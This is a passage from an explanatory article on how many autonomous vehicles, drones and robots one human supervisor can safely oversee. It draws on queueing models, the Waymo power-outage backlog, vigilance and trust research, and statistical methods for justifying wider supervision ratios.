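When the cars were unconnected, the number of supervisors needed rose with the share of self-driving cars, because each additional car brought more merges to supervise. Cooperative cars also added merges, but they made other cars' merges safer, so the number of supervisors needed tended to fall as their share grew.

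The researchers also made a rougher estimate that assumes a person supervises every merge, dangerous or not. A 15-mile trip at 50 miles an hour lasts 18 minutes. If it includes one merge that takes a supervisor a minute, one person could cover 18 cars, provided the merges came with no gaps or overlaps. If they came at random, the Erlang B formula implies that one supervisor with that workload would miss about half of them.

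All these results come from calculations, not tests with real cars or supervisors. The calculations assume a single-lane ring road and cooperative cars that control their paths perfectly. Hickert and colleagues left the effect of slowing down on traffic for later work. The percentages could change a great deal on a real motorway, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Preventing a request saves more than adding someone to answer it, especially when the request cannot wait.

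### Learning from each request in Fleet-DAgger

Machines can also need less help because they learn from the help they get. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, built a system in which a few supervisors look after many robots that all run the same control program. (DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation", an existing method of learning from human corrections.) The system works as follows:

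1. **Starting point.** The researchers train the shared program on recorded demonstrations. In the simulations these were 5,000 examples, each pairing a situation with an action.
2. **Ranking.** At every time step, software gives each robot a priority score. In the version the researchers favour, robots that have failed and cannot continue come first, such as a walking robot that has fallen over. Next come robots whose control program is uncertain what to do, which the software judges by how far several neural networks disagree about the next action. Robots that seem likely to fail soon come last.
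3. **Assignment.** Free supervisors go to the highest-ranked robots that nobody is helping. Each stays for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.
4. **Help.** The supervisor resets a robot that has failed, or steers one that has not.
5. **Learning.** Each steered step becomes a new example, made up of the robot's situation and the supervisor's action. Resets add no examples. The software retrains the shared program on everything collected so far, and the whole fleet uses the result.

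The ranking is different for an initial period, when failed robots score zero and stay where they are. The program is still poor then, so a robot would soon fail again after a reset, and the supervisors' time is better spent on teaching.

To compare ways of ranking the robots, the researchers defined a return on human effort:

return = (supervisors ÷ robots) × successes ÷ (1 + human time)

Human time is the total time that supervisors spend on robots, in hundreds of time steps. Adding 1 to it prevents division by zero. If ten supervisors of 100 robots spend 99 units of time on them and the robots complete 1,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 ÷ (99 + 1) = 1. If the return rises during a run, each unit of help is producing more successes than before.

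Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Their ranking gave more successes and a higher return than every alternative, with a return up to 8.8 times as high. They then let the trained robots work without any further steering:

| Who got help during training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube |
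|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, recorded demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Robots ranked by failure, uncertainty and risk | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The supervising program itself, for comparison | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The figures are numbers of successes. Helping robots at random, for about the same total time, worked almost as well as the ranking on two-legged walking and better on the cube. Most of the improvement in what the robots learned therefore came from getting any help during the work, and less from choosing which robot to help.

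The number of supervisors also mattered. One supervisor for 100 walking robots had no time to teach, because the robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. Ten supervisors gave the highest return, and raising the number from 25 to 50 barely changed the number of successes. If a company starts with too few supervisors, its robots may not learn enough to need less supervision later.

The simulated supervisors were computer programs that already knew the task, understood each robot's situation perfectly and switched between robots without delay. The model therefore leaves out the imperfect understanding and switching delays that Olsen and Wood, and Cummings and Mitchell, found to be important. The researchers also tried the system with four real robot arms pushing blocks, with two members of their team as supervisors. Their ranking still performed best, but by a small margin. People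 often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a program that learns from them can look uncertain when it needs no help.

Learning would lower the delivery company's request rate. If each van requested help once an hour instead of twice, two supervisors could share all 60 vans, widening the ratio to one to thirty. The mean wait would be 20 seconds, shorter than it was with three supervisors at the higher request rate.

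### When many machines ask at once

All these waiting times assume independent requests. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a support centre for driverless cars where requests come in batches. A car approaching something it cannot interpret sends its situation to the centre. Software simulates many ways the next moments might go, and remote workers choose a path for each, so the car has an answer ready for whichever one occurs.

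Suppose each request from the delivery vans arrived as a batch of ten six-second jobs. The work would still occupy two supervisors on average, but at least ten people would have to be free at once for every job to start immediately. Staffing for the average workload would leave much of each batch waiting. Daw and colleagues therefore chose the number of staff based on the probability that a new batch would raise the number of jobs above the number of people.

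They proved that as batches and staff grow in proportion, the backlog comes closer to a pattern of rising suddenly when a batch arrives and then falling steadily. Variations in handling time average out in a large centre, but the sudden rises remain. The company's shared queue worked better as it grew because the vans' requests were unrelated. A bigger centre gets much less of that benefit if its batches grow too.

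Daw and colleagues concluded that remote support already needed far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Their data included 2018 reports of how often self-driving test cars in California needed a human to take over. Such averages give little information about a day when one event stops a large part of a fleet.

If all 60 vans ask for help at the same moment, the three supervisors have 60 minutes of work between them, and the last van waits about 20 minutes. Sharing makes no difference in this case, because assigning each supervisor 20 vans would take just as long.

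| Vans | Supervisors | Ratio | Mean wait, independent requests | Time to clear the queue if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | One to twenty | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60 | 3, shared | One to twenty | 27 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 120 | 6, shared | One to twenty | 9 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 60, asking half as often | 2, shared | One to thirty | 20 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 60 | 30, shared | One to two | Almost none | 2 minutes |

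On normal days, the wait for an answer depends on how often the vans ask, how long each answer takes and how many supervisors share the queue. When all the vans ask at once, the wait depends almost entirely on the number of vans per supervisor and the time each answer takes. The vans that had learned to ask half as often waited less on normal days, but this allowed each supervisor to cover more vans, which makes a general stoppage last 50% longer. A long record of short waits is therefore no evidence that a fleet could cope with a general stoppage.

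San Francisco had a stoppage of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes how driverless taxis belonging to Alphabet's Waymo stopped mid-journey after the traffic lights went out.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. These requests spiked and then formed a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

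A Waymo manager later told city officials that the cars coped at first but had difficulty as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the number may have been lower because one car can stop several times.

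The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* records that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. The surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for the emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

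Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made or how long each waited, so outsiders cannot compare the event with a queueing model. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company largely repeated its account of the backlog at a hearing before the state regulator in January 2026. That account has some support from Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once.

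Relying on extra staff alone would be expensive. The delivery company would need 30 supervisors to clear all 60 requests in two minutes, and they would have almost nothing to do on other days. Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue but also removes a human check, so a wrong decision at a dark junction could be a silent failure.

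The company also told the city that it had set up a form of triage. Ranking requests changes which vehicles wait, though the total work stays the same. In a queue of 60 vans, the one blocking an ambulance could be answered first instead of waiting 20 minutes at the back. The best order also depends on which cars are stuck behind others, as with the vans in a narrow street. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. A system that treats each request separately could assign a supervisor to a car that has no room to move.

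Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo eventually stopped taking passengers in the area and told its cars to pull over. A car parked at the kerb, unlike one stopped in the middle of a junction, can wait an hour for a supervisor without holding anyone up.

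## What supervisors miss, and when they trust too much or too little

Supervisors with time to spare often miss or mishandle problems, although the queueing formulas assume that a free supervisor notices the next problem and deals with it correctly. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues describe an exploratory simulation at NASA in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four small drones mapping a wildfire. In one scenario, a drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast. The battery data was on the pilots' screens and they rated their workload as low, yet only two of the ten acted. When bad weather reduced visibility for all four drones, five of the ten acted.

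### Attention during uneventful watching

In the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports the classic experiment, in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the watcher had to press a key. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four in each later half-hour.

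Anyone paying attention could see the jumps, so the task got no harder over time. A supervisor of reliable vans has a worse problem. Mackworth's signals came 24 times an hour and always looked the same, whereas a van might mistake wet cement for road once in several months, and nobody could tell the supervisor in advance what the next mistake would look like. But a control room is less monotonous than a blank dial, and routine requests give the supervisor something to do.

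Mackworth found that people kept up their early performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. If each supervisor at the delivery company watches twelve vans but rests for half the shift, the company needs one supervisor for every six vans, unless supervisors can do other useful work between watches.

### Regaining situation awareness

Even a supervisor who responds to an alarm at once may not understand what is happening. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with different amounts of help from a program that recommended or made decisions. Then the program failed. People who had left the decisions entirely to the program took longer to decide for themselves. They could report the facts about as well as those who had worked by hand but had a poorer grasp of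 what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working out a problem to passively watching the program's answer.

Interruptions have a similar effect. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, cite an experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues, who showed students one, two or three videos of vehicles and interrupted half of the students. The interruptions significantly reduced the students' understanding of the situation but not their perception of its details. So a supervisor returning from a phone call might know where two vans are but not realise they are about to meet in a lane too narrow for both.

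It takes time to recover this understanding. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation returned control to them. Nickerson and Skiena (2005) argue in *Attention and Communication* that a remote operator's attention has to build up before the operator takes over a vehicle. They also cite a study in which the average remote-driving intervention lasted 161 seconds, and doubt that anyone could keep monitoring other vehicles during that time. If the operator were responsible for twelve vans, one such intervention would leave the other eleven unwatched, for a total of almost half an hour of unwatched driving.

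Nickerson and Skiena propose planning routes so that only one vehicle at a time reaches a place where it needs a human operator, such as a busy roundabout. They show that the best spacing becomes very hard to compute for many vehicles on different routes, and that traffic can disrupt the plan. If the vehicles can pull over, each can wait until the operator is free.

### Why people check reliable automation less

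*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the standard demonstration of complacency. In its first experiment, 24 people used a flight simulator, steering and managing the fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They had to catch any faults the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with constant reliability caught 33 per cent of the faults that the software missed, compared with 82 per cent for people with varying reliability.

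When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the faults the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, their attention had evidently gone to those tasks. Shifting attention this way is often sensible, since a supervisor who checks a reliable van less often has more time for one in trouble. It becomes dangerous when the reliable van's rare failures are serious, because the right number of checks depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is.

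To help keep supervisors alert without making the vans less reliable, the company could insert simulated faults into the video feeds. Supervisors would have more faults to find, and the company could measure how many they catch.

### How trust forms and changes

According to Lee and See's review, people base their trust in a machine on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. A supervisor who has only seen a self-driving van perform well can't tell whether it will also do well in snow, but one who knows that it steers by painted lane markings can guess that it won't, because snow covers them.

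Trust also affects what people learn about a machine. People who distrust it use it little, so they see little evidence that could change their minds. People who trust it fully stop checking it and see only the failures that it reports or that cause obvious damage.

Early failures carry extra weight because supervisors have little else to judge by. A van that first fails on its third trip has a success rate of 67 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for one that first fails on its 300th. People don't calculate these rates, but their trust depends on past experience as well as the latest event. In experiments by Lee and Moray with a simulated pasteurisation plant, trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. A bad first week could therefore leave supervisors checking too much for some time after engineers had repaired the vans.

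A long run of success can lead supervisors to trust the vans too much. After 300 good trips, one failure hardly changes the overall success rate, even if a software update has just made the vans worse. Many of those trips may also have been unwatched, and an unwatched trip shows only that the van reported no problem.

Supervisors find it harder to judge reliability when it varies between conditions. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity for how closely it is tied to a particular function or moment. Suppose vans misjudge one junction in 1,000 in dry weather and one in 50 in heavy rain, and a tenth of their crossings are in heavy rain. The average is about one in 345. A supervisor whose trust matched that average would check too often in dry weather. In heavy rain, the vans would fail about seven times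 as often as the supervisor expected.

Workload also affects how much people rely on a machine. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Biros and colleagues in which heavier workloads led people to use automation even when they trusted it little. A supervisor who doubts the vans may still stop checking them for lack of time if the company assigns more.

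### How misplaced trust distorts the ratio

Besides changing how long supervisors leave each van alone, misplaced trust distorts the records on which a company bases its next ratio.

Suppose a group of vans needs help 100 times in a month. The vans request help in 70 cases, and the other 30 are silent failures that an attentive supervisor could catch. A distrustful supervisor handles all 100 and steps in another 80 times unnecessarily, so the log shows 180 interventions. A complacent supervisor answers the 70 requests but misses the 30 silent failures, so the log shows 70 interventions.

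The vans are identical, but a manager who judged them by the log would think the second group far better. The manager would keep too few vans per supervisor in the first group and add more in the second, where 30 failures a month already go uncaught. Supervisors in the second group would then have even less time to check each van, so interventions per van may fall again and seem to justify another increase. To break this cycle, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on supervisors noticing failures, such as later review of a random sample of recordings.

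### How many vehicles people can watch

Published estimates of the limit vary widely. Chancey and Politowicz list studies that suggest two, four, five or eight aircraft, and one that suggests twelve missiles. They also mention that the delivery company Zipline has operated with one person for every 24 drones. *Overloaded, Underloaded or in Control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, attributes much of the disagreement to studies that combine monitoring vehicles with helping them, because helping can take any amount of time. Their experiment therefore tested monitoring alone.

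Twenty-four people watched simulated driverless vehicles travelling around Coventry. Each person had four 15-minute sessions, one each with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. The screen showed the view from the front of each vehicle, with a coloured border indicating the vehicle's estimate of the risk. When a vehicle stopped, the screen also showed a timer and a message giving the reason. Participants had to decide whether a stopped vehicle needed help and, if so, pass it to an imaginary colleague. Most stopped vehicles moved off again without help. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop that might call for help, such as staying still after the light had turned green.

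Supervisors' situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and their monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, misjudged situations and handed over vehicles that needed no help. Crandall and Cummings had seen similar micromanagement in people supervising two robots.

The evidence on nine vehicles is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people could manage temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance. Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably" at nine and gives five as the safe maximum. The peer-reviewed account deserves more weight, but with 24 participants, a modest drop could go undetected by a significance test. Awareness was best at five vehicles, but the experiment did not show that six was unsafe.

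People with more vehicles also had more decisions to make. Someone with three vehicles had a doubtful stop about every three minutes, and someone with nine had one about every 67 seconds. The best results may have come from having a decision every two minutes rather than from having five vehicles. If each vehicle had a doubtful stop only once a day, a person watching five of them would have almost nothing to do, much like the people watching Mackworth's dial. The sessions were also too short to show the decline that Mackworth found after half an hour.

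The limit of four attributed to NASA's Langley Research Center has weaker support. The magazine Aerospace America reports that Langley researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor monitored only one. The researchers then simulated supervising several aircraft and asked operators for comments. When operators saw still images of a display for ten vehicles, they worried that the amount of information would reduce their attention. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

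Virginia Stouffer, a consultant in the audience, told the magazine that the researchers considered more than four aircraft problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told it that the limit depends on what the operator has to do. The finding is therefore a warning from experienced operators about one display, and no one measured how performance changed between four and ten aircraft.

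Chancey and Politowicz then designed a more direct test. Pilots and drone operators watch recordings of two or four aircraft while a memory task interrupts them for different lengths of time. The recording stops at intervals so they can answer questions about each aircraft's position, height and direction. The researchers planned for thirty participants and had tested eight by October 2024. This design can show whether people are less aware of the aircraft when watching four instead of two, but it can't locate a limit above four.

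They chose those numbers to bracket the one-to-three ratio proposed by Wisk, a company developing self-flying air taxis. AIN (2026) reports that Wisk has since tested its ratio with NASA in a simulation of flights around San Francisco Bay, where supervisors talked to air traffic controllers in routine and abnormal situations. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload among the simulation's measures. The simulation is a more realistic test than showing operators still images, because answering a controller takes attention away from the other two aircraft.

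### Four drones at four levels of autonomy

Rebensky and colleagues kept the number of drones at four and changed how much the drones decided. Their analysis covers 41 people, most with little or no drone experience. In each five-minute mission, the drones flew along four routes and photographed soldiers. The participant had to make sure that each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose the safest route for a convoy. Each person flew one mission at each level:

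- **Manual:** the drone found the soldiers and the person classified them.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a classification and the person made the selection.
- **Consent:** the drone selected a classification and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone classified the soldier and filed the result, which the person could review and change.

The drones were about 92 per cent reliable. In each mission they missed two targets and, except at the manual level, misclassified two others.

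| Level | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | People who chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

Consent and veto gave significantly better identification and lower workload than the other two levels. But people left more of the drones' misclassifications uncorrected as autonomy increased, and most under veto. Under veto they also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people had become complacent, and conclude that consent was best. The evidence for preferring consent to veto is thin, because there were few errors to catch and the two levels did not differ significantly in identification or workload.

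The study shows why workload is a poor guide to how many drones one person can supervise, though it provides no direct evidence of what that number is. A manager who saw that workload was lowest under veto might add a fifth and a sixth drone, although people supervising four were already letting more errors through.

Asking the supervisors whether they trusted the drones would not have revealed the problem either, because average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels. The researchers had also excluded six people with extreme trust or distrust, who might have been the furthest from checking the drones as much as the drones needed.

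### What alerts and assistants change

In the wildfire simulation, Dulchinos and colleagues also gave the pilots an automated assistant. It displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a message when the score changed and recommended a response once the score reached 50. The pilots decided whether to follow the recommendation.

| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
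|---|---|---|
| Battery fault on one drone | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bad weather affecting all four | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the assistant, pilots took an average of 34 seconds to respond to the weather, while the five who responded without it took 67 seconds. Yet after each trial, pilots rated their own situation awareness almost the same with and without the assistant, at 27.3 and 27.4 out of 46. People who miss a fault don't know they missed it, so a company can't use such ratings to find out that its supervisors are overseeing too many machines.

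The assistant clearly helped with these two events, but the researchers had scripted its messages and it never gave bad advice. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations both times, and the tenth acted before one arrived. The simulation does not show whether they would have rejected a wrong recommendation or noticed a fault the assistant overlooked. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that many would not, once the assistant had been right for long enough. All the pilots had four drones, so the simulation also did not test whether the assistant would let them supervise more.

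In the Coventry experiment, a vehicle's border turned amber after it had been stationary for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, sometimes removed this alert and expected people to miss more vehicles that needed help. Instead, people intervened more often, whether or not help was needed. They were more likely to step in the longer a vehicle stood still, and over half of the needless interventions were for vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. The alert was missing only from a vehicle's last stop in a session, so the timing may also have contributed.

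The vehicles' messages had the strongest effect on whether people intervened. People intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle requested help and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. Holding back was usually right, because most stops needed no help. But the more closely supervisors follow a vehicle's own assessment, the less they protect against failures it does not report.

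Some designers hope that better interfaces will remove the limit on how many machines one person can supervise, and they have some good evidence. Porat and colleagues' operators went from five drones to at least fifteen after several redesigns, and the Langley researchers' doubts about ten vehicles were partly about their display. In military trials, one person has supervised a hundred robots. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that some driverless transport companies propose one remote operator for more than 30 vehicles. Its review of the research found that remote operators had poorer situation awareness, higher workload and less ability to intervene in time, and it recommends avoiding or restricting some remote roles.

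A display can only highlight problems that software has detected. Suppose twelve vans have 40 faults a month and the software detects 38. A good interface might let one supervisor handle those 38 easily, and even 76 with 24 vans. But the undetected faults would also double, from two to four, and the supervisor would have half as much time to look at each van. Better detection software would leave fewer undetected faults, but their rarity would make each one harder for a person to catch. The company would need some other protection against those faults, such as a separate system that checks the vans' decisions or a speed low enough to limit the damage.

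## The evidence for granting independence and the triggers for withdrawing it

Before a company assigns more machines to each supervisor, it needs to know how often the machines ask for help, which determines the supervisors' workload, and how often they fail silently, which determines much of the harm. Requests for help are easy to count because every one is logged, but a silent failure is logged only if somebody notices it.

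Reducing the rate of requests for help can increase the rate of silent failures. Suppose the delivery vans each ask for help twice an hour, and engineers retrain them to decide half of those cases alone. Each van then makes one extra decision an hour. If it gets one in 1,000 of these wrong, it has one more silent failure every 1,000 hours, but the supervisors notice only that their workload has halved.

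### How reliable the machines must become

Suppose a van fails silently once every 1,000 hours, and a supervisor catches 90 per cent of these failures when watching one van but 40 per cent when watching ten.

| Vans per supervisor | Silent failures in 10,000 van-hours | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Uncaught failures rise sixfold although the vans are the same. For the wider ratio to be as safe as the narrower one, the vans must become six times more reliable and fail silently only once in 6,000 hours. In general:

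required improvement = share missed at the wider ratio ÷ share missed at the narrower ratio

The better the original supervision, the more reliable the vans must become to replace it. If a supervisor with one van caught 99 per cent of failures, the vans would need to become sixty times more reliable. With the original catch rate of 90 per cent, they would need to become ten times more reliable if the new supervisors only answered requests and caught no silent failures.

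This calculation treats all silent failures as equally harmful. A supervisor with ten vans might concentrate on the ones near a school and still catch most of the worst failures, in which case a sixfold improvement would be more than enough. But the worst failures may develop within seconds, leaving someone watching ten vans little chance of catching them. The company could test this by varying the severity of the simulated faults it plants in the video feeds and comparing the results at each ratio.

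### Hours without a failure

In Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, there is a simple formula for how long machines must run without failing to support a claim about their failure rate. In hours, it is

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

where F is the failure rate per hour that the company wants to rule out, C is the confidence it wants and n is the number of failure-free hours it needs. For a rate below one in 10,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence, n is about 30,000 hours. Sixty vans running ten hours a day would take 50 days.

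Uncaught failures also occur at a rate of one in 10,000 hours when each van has its own supervisor. To show directly that one person supervising ten vans does as well, the company would need 30,000 hours at the new ratio without an uncaught failure.

The 95 per cent means only that if the true rate were one failure in 10,000 hours or worse, the chance of a clean run this long would be at most 5 per cent. Good vans can also fail the test. Even if the true rate were one failure in 60,000 hours, six times better than required, there would be a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure during the run. After one failure, the company would need about 47,000 hours in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

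The test also becomes impractical for very rare events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no worse than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles could be enough for them. A delivery company should therefore count silent failures of every severity, although it must then assume that fewer small errors also mean fewer serious ones.

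Engineers have long used such figures for other safety equipment. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists the failure-free hours or uses needed for different claims. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the annex is for information and is not a requirement.

### What engineers know before a trial

The formula requires the same 30,000 hours whether or not the vans' maker tested them thoroughly beforehand. Bayesian inference can take earlier evidence into account. It starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each possible failure rate seemed before the trial, and updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new van, and when a trial has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

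Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the vans meet a certain target. The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. After n hours without a failure, the company can claim at least this much confidence that the true rate is no worse than p:

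confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the target rate and θ is the confidence before the trial that the vans meet it. In the worst case, the vans either just meet the target or are slightly worse than p.

Suppose the target is one silent failure in a million hours, and the company wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

| Confidence in the target before the trial | Failure-free hours needed |
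|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 52,000 |

The required length of a trial depends on the strength of the earlier evidence. For deaths on American roads, Zhao and colleagues calculated that a trial would need 69 million miles with 90 per cent prior confidence, a quarter of what the simple formula requires, and 476 million miles with 10 per cent, which is more than the formula requires.

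One proposed source of high prior confidence is a simple backup system, separate from the machine-learning software, that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods and find out how often similar systems checked the same way later turned out to have faults.

The main objection is that the company has a reason to overstate its prior confidence, and a short trial can't reveal this. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much this matters. Suppose experts are 99 per cent sure that an aircraft type has a fatal fault on at most one flight in a billion, but the rate could be as high as one in 1,000 if they are wrong. The upper limit on the risk of the next flight is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1 per cent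 chance that the experts are wrong. Bishop and colleagues recommend studying how often safety claims in an industry have been wrong, and by how much. Someone independent of the vans' maker should use such a record to set the prior confidence.

### From a small fleet to a larger one

A company can't wait for decades of evidence before it runs its first vans. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) argue that it can start with a claim about safety over a limited period. Safe operation on a small scale then justifies operation on a somewhat larger scale, which produces more evidence, and so on.

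The method needs a prior probability that the machine has no dangerous faults. It then gives a confidence horizon, which is the amount of future operation the company can expect to be free of mishaps, at a chosen level of confidence. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

For 95 per cent confidence and a prior probability of 92 per cent, the horizon is five times the amount of mishap-free operation so far. If twelve vans have run for a year without a mishap, the company can be 95 per cent confident about the next 60 van-years, which is five years for the same twelve vans or one year for sixty. With a prior probability of 82 per cent, the horizon would be only as long as the past record. A horizon 100 times as long as the record needs a prior of about 95 per cent, so almost all the confidence in it must come from what the company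 believed beforehand.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. Its horizon drops to ten months before growing again. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months.

The argument holds under several conditions:

- The vehicles and the way the company uses them stay the same.
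- Past trips are representative of future ones, so a summer trial says little about winter.
- There are no mishaps. A single one removes the basis for the claim.
- There are good grounds for the prior probability.

Bishop and colleagues think machines in controlled places, such as mines, could meet these conditions throughout their working lives. For cars sold to the public, they think the method is suitable only for early operation. Machine-learning software is unlikely to be free of dangerous faults, but over a short period a very low failure rate has almost the same effect as a rate of zero.

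A wider supervision ratio breaks the first condition. The vans with one supervisor each had no mishaps partly because those supervisors caught nine out of ten silent failures. The argument can justify going from twelve vans to sixty at the same ratio, but not from one van per supervisor to ten. The company should therefore try the new ratio on a few vans first, then use their record to extend it to more.

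### What spoils the evidence

When a supervisor brakes to stop a van from hitting a cyclist, nobody learns whether the van would have braked by itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with automatic safety monitors, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to use data recorded before the braking to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other road users might have reacted, and the answer depends on the simulation.

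The records also need to distinguish types of error. A log with four errors in 50,000 decisions might contain two needless stops and two missed hazards, or four missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that assessments based on such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessors try to be cautious.

Counting takeovers has both problems, and the count also depends on how much supervisors trust the vans. Zhao and colleagues warn that judging safety by this count would encourage companies to reduce takeovers rather than danger.

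An hour of driving counts as failure-free only if someone would have noticed a failure. If supervisors catch 40 per cent of silent failures, 30,000 hours without a known failure support only a claim of no more than one silent failure in 4,000 hours. If nobody watches and reviewers later find no failures in 5 per cent of the recordings, they have 1,500 hours of evidence, enough to rule out a rate of one in 500 hours. Crashes and complaints would reveal some other failures, but not a van running a red light on an empty street.

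Most of the hours in even a complete record can come from easy conditions. If only 600 of the 30,000 clean hours were in heavy rain, the company can claim a failure rate in heavy rain no better than one in 200 hours. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each type of situation. Operating in all of them requires much more data, but the company can begin with the conditions for which it has enough.

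Evidence from one set of conditions can still be useful in another, but it may count for much less. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the invented example of a vehicle that has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of the total in the colder months and 9 per cent in the warmer ones, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the vehicle will be at least as safe in the warmer months. Even so, 1,000 failure-free situations from the colder months replace only about 120 from the warmer ones. The evidence loses this much value even though conditions have become easier, so a company moving its vans from quiet streets to street markets should expect to start almost from the beginning.

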